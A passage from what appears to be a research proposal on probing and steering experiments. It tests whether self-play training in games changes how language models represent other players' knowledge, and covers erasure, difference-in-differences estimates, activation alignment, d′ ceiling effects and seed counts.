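The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover an erased label. It adds that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance, so an AUC above 0.5 after erasure does not mean the eraser failed. *MANCE* (2026) describes one source of leakage, in which two classes have the same average but different spreads. It removes the two directions in which the spreads differ most, and the researchers could do the same before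 testing a nonlinear probe.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the expected effect of self-play relative to the single-player task. In the last row, the eraser is fitted on stories at the trained checkpoint.

| Measure | Reuse | Stronger use | Addition | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen story probe, people in stories | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
| Refitted probe, people in stories | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
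| Refitted probe, self-play opponents | Same | Same | Rises | Rises |
| Effect of the old direction on the trained model's moves | Same | Rises | Same or weaker | Could go either way |
| Effect of the new direction on the starting checkpoint's moves | Like the old direction | Like the old direction | Weak | Weak |
| Opponent decoding after erasure | Stays low | Stays low | Rises | Rises |

Probe accuracy is the same under reuse and stronger use, so only steering can distinguish them. Addition and overwriting differ mainly in what happens to the model's representations of people in stories. Under overwriting, the old direction might still affect the model's moves if the directions that once represented people's knowledge now represent information about opponents. Erasing the starting checkpoint's subspace from the trained model would test this, because in that case the erasure would also remove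 the information about opponents.

### Calculating the difference in differences

A refitted probe that improves during self-play is not enough to show that self-play taught the model about opponents, because any training might have had the same effect. A difference in differences subtracts the change in a control arm. If A is a probe's accuracy, then

DiD = (A_self-play, after − A_self-play, before) − (A_control, after − A_control, before)

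Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this calculation on language-model checkpoints in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They estimated how much training on a text improved a model's prediction of it by subtracting the improvement on texts the model had not trained on. The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Here, that means that without an opponent, a model in the self-play arm would have changed as much as one in the single-player arm. An arm that collapses, as *SPIRAL*'s did against random opponents, would violate this assumption.

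These accuracies of refitted probes are invented:

| Arm | People in stories, before | People in stories, after | Self-play opponents, before | Self-play opponents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 82% | 84% | 76% | 90% |
| Fixed opponent | 82% | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Imitation | 82% | 83% | 76% | 82% |
| Single-player task | 82% | 84% | 76% | 81% |

Accuracy on self-play opponents rises by 14 points in the self-play arm and 5 in the single-player arm, a difference in differences of 9 points. For people in stories, accuracy rises by 2 points in both arms, so the difference is 0. Self-play has therefore added 9 points specific to opponents, which fits addition if the gain survives erasure. The same calculation against the fixed-opponent arm gives 4 points, so 5 of the 9 come from having any opponent and the other 4 require one that keeps improving. Against the imitation arm it gives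 8 points, so reading the transcripts would explain only 1 of the 9.

All four arms start from the same checkpoint, so comparing the "after" columns would give the same answers as comparing the changes in accuracy. The "before" accuracies still matter for interpretation, because a 9-point difference could also arise if self-play changed nothing and the single-player task damaged the representation.

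### Confounds and their remedies

If self-play rotates all the activations together, an old probe can fail even though nothing specific to beliefs has changed. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, have a method for comparing different models that would also help here. They run both models on ordinary encyclopedia sentences and fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other. Between two checkpoints, this would be

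h_before ≈ M h_after + c

An old probe with weights w then gives the score w·(M h_after + c), so its weights for the new checkpoint are Mᵀw. In the earlier example, training flipped the sign of every activation's second entry. M flips it back, so the old weights (1, −1) become (1, 1), matching the refitted probe's. Steering directions need a separate map, fitted to predict the new activations from the old ones.

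The text used for alignment must not involve players or what they know, or the map could learn to translate the belief direction and hide a real change. If the old probe fails even after alignment but a refitted one works, self-play has probably moved the belief direction relative to the model's other representations. A poor map could also produce this result. Sadeghi and Becker found that their maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts they were testing. Applying the same map to a probe for an unrelated property, such as whether a review is positive, would help detect a poor map.

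*Ceiling effects* can make a large change look small. One remedy is to convert AUC to d′, the number of standard deviations between the classes, with d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC). Suppose the AUC rises from 0.98 to 0.995 for people in stories and from 0.70 to 0.78 for opponents. The AUC gain is much larger for opponents, but d′ rises by 0.74 for people and by only 0.35 for opponents. Because the choice of scale can reverse the sign of a difference in differences, the researchers should choose one before they see the results. A perfect score like the one Nabi reported makes d′ infinite, so it calls for harder test items instead.

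Visible reasoning causes another problem, because a probe placed after the words "the seeker saw the box" may only be detecting those words. Self-play can also change how much a model writes. In *SPIRAL*, the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none without a correction that tracks each role's average score separately. The simplest remedy is to follow Sobotka and colleagues and probe the last token of a prompt that asks only for a move.

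A probe at that position misses anything the model works out by reasoning. In Das and Dube's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the model's answer about its opponent typically settled 29% of the way through its reasoning if the opponent always defected, but 88% of the way through if the opponent copied the model's last move. The researchers should therefore also give both checkpoints the same written reasoning, first from one checkpoint and then from the other, and probe before the text states what the seeker knows. Probing that early can work, since in one round Das and Dube could decode the word "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

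Steering results depend on the size of the push, and the same push may be large for one checkpoint and small for another. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect, which they measure on a set N of neutral sentences:

K = (1/|N|) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x))

Here p₀ and p_T are the model's probabilities for the next token after sentence x, without and with steering. KL measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The researchers would adjust the strength of each direction until K was equal in all four combinations of direction and checkpoint. They should also steer with a random direction at the same K, because equal disruption on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disruption in a game.

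A better probe can be a worse steering direction. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on three models, steering with the best truthfulness probe changed answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the class averages, when side effects were equal. If the researchers steered with probe weights, refitting the probe after self-play could make it look as if self-play had weakened the model's use of the information. They should use probes to detect the information and the difference between class averages to steer.

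Probes may also make the inference themselves. The 75% limit guards against this for linear probes. A predictor trained directly on the prompt, like the one Sobotka and colleagues used, would catch cues that the researchers had overlooked. These cues don't necessarily cancel in the subtraction, because training can make the same cue easier for a probe to read.

The last problem is having too few training runs. Lesci and colleagues distinguish an effect in one trained model from the average effect over many runs with different random seeds. Testing one model on thousands of prompts gives a precise estimate only for that model. The intervals that Xie and colleagues report have this limitation because they describe variation between matches.

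Suppose five seeds gave differences in differences of 9, 14, 2, 11 and −1 points. The average is 7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15, so the true effect could be zero. With this much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect would require about nine seeds. Nine seeds, four arms and two starting points make 72 training runs, not counting the networks trained from scratch. *SPIRAL* used eight H100 GPUs for its 400-step runs, so a project with less computing power might keep the nine seeds and drop one starting point.

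### Outcomes that would stay ambiguous

Self-play might build its opponent model from the inherited one, using the same directions. Erasing those directions would then remove both, and it would look as if self-play had only reused the inherited model. A probe for a habit found only in self-play opponents, such as the private colour hints in Hanabi, could still show that part of the opponent model was acquired during self-play.

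If the old direction affected moves more after self-play, the model might be using other players' knowledge more, but training might also have made it respond more strongly to everything in the prompt. The researchers could check this by steering along a direction for the cost of moving the item. If that direction's effect grew just as much, they could not conclude that self-play had specifically strengthened the model's use of other players' knowledge.

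The new direction might also work well in the starting checkpoint, even though a probe there could barely decode what the seeker knows. As with refusal, that would suggest that the model inherited the response but acquired the ability to trigger it. None of the four hypotheses describes this combination.

Accuracy on stories could fall without any overwriting. After thousands of games, the model might no longer evaluate statements about characters by the time it reaches the final token, even though it still could when asked. Adding direct questions and a few worked examples to the prompt would test for this. If accuracy stayed low, the information might still be there in a nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe might recover it, but the probe could be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the model.

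If none of the measures changed, that would be evidence for reuse only if the model had learned to play well. Suppose the hider learned to move the item much more often when the seeker knew its location, while probe accuracy and steering effects stayed the same. That result would be hard to explain under the other hypotheses. But a hider that moved the item equally often whether or not the seeker knew its location would not have needed to represent the seeker's knowledge, so we could learn little from its activations about what models can learn through competition.
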